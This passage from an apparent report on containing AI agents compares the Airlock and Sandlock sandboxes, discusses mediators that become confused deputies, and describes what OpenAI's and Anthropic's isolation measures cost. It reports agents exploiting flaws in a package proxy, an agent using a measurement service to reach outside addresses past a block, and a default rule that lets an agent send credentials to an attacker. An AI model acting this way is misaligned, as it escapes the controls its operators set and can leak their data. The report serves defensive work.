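The guarantees do not cover misuse of an approved service either. Airlock is built on OpenShell, the NVIDIA system whose default rules let an agent send a file of credentials to an attacker through GitHub. Airlock would prevent the agent from obtaining any keys stored in the second machine. But if the policy allowed uploads to GitHub, the agent could still send out any other file it could read, and the log would record the connection.

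### Sandlock: confinement with ordinary Linux features

*Sandlock* (May 2026) describes a tool for a developer's own computer, where starting a virtual machine for every short command would be slow. The tool runs each command as an ordinary process, without a virtual machine or container, and restricts it using features already in Linux. Landlock limits the files and network ports the process can use, and seccomp filters the requests it makes to the kernel.

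Sandlock has the kernel enforce rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervising program handles rules that depend on what the command does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. If neither can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the request.

| | Airlock | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Host's operating system | May be malicious | Must be trusted |
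| Agent exploits a flaw in the kernel it runs on | Policies and log still hold | Outside the threat model |
| Requirements | Processors with special protection | Linux 6.12 or later, and no administrator rights |
| Measured cost | About 7% more time per task | About 5 milliseconds per command |

In the developers' tests, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command, and a database ran as fast under Sandlock as without it. All ten checks of the restrictions passed, but they covered simple violations, such as reading a forbidden file, and not attacks on the kernel. The developers say that a small virtual machine "remains the right answer" when potentially hostile customers share a computer.

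Sandlock can narrow an exemption by allowing network access while a package installs and withdrawing it when the tests begin. It can also divide a task into stages, so that the stage that reads private files has no network access and the stage with network access sees those files only through a channel the developer has set up. It can hold file changes in a separate layer until the host program accepts or discards them. In the Cursor cases, this might have kept the agent's files away from the code editor, if someone had examined the changes before accepting them.

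Like many other filters, Sandlock can't see inside encrypted web traffic unless the operator installs a certificate for the purpose.

### Whether mediation only moves the trust

Most of these designs place a mediator, a program the operator has to trust, between the agent and the resources it tries to access. OpenAI's package proxy was such a mediator, installed to reduce direct contact with the internet. Adding a new mediator therefore arguably just creates another exemption.

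OpenAI's own tests give this argument some support. Even without Artifactory, the research infrastructure needed connections for performance measurements, logs and authentication. In one test that Huxiu describes, an agent reached a part of the measurement service that was supposed to be blocked, and the service then contacted outside addresses on the agent's behalf. The service had become a confused deputy, as the package proxy had in the spring. This time OpenAI found the flaw by looking for it, and has since repaired it.

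Moving trust can still be worthwhile if the new component does less than the old one. Artifactory handled many package formats, renewed login tokens and ran plugins, and agents exploited flaws in several of these functions. A program that only checks a destination and relays data has fewer places to attack and is easier to examine thoroughly, which was also Rushby's reason for keeping the censor small. Airlock only partly meets this standard, because its checking programs run on a complete operating system. An offline package server is better where practical, because it has no connection to guard. OpenAI has also extended its isolation rules to software that an agent could compromise through the output the software processes, so some of the trusted helpers now have their own sandboxes.

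### What the changes cost

As part of the repairs, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Many workloads for Astra, a model with especially strong hacking skills, also remained paused until staff could move them to the new environments. Staff gave safety research priority, which means the new rules had delayed some of it too. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did.

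In the spring, about 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. After the July incidents, the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some still needed human review at the end of August.

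Isolation also makes some tests less informative. Evaluators can't see how an offline model would use public information or tools during an attack, and attackers outside a laboratory will have both. Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need an internet connection. For those, it plans to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its declared scope.

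While these designs narrow exemptions, agents doing ordinary work are getting more access. In its May post on containment, Anthropic separated the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and wrote that the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused a year earlier. It says refusing would now give up too much useful work, because agents can do the work of a person or even a team.
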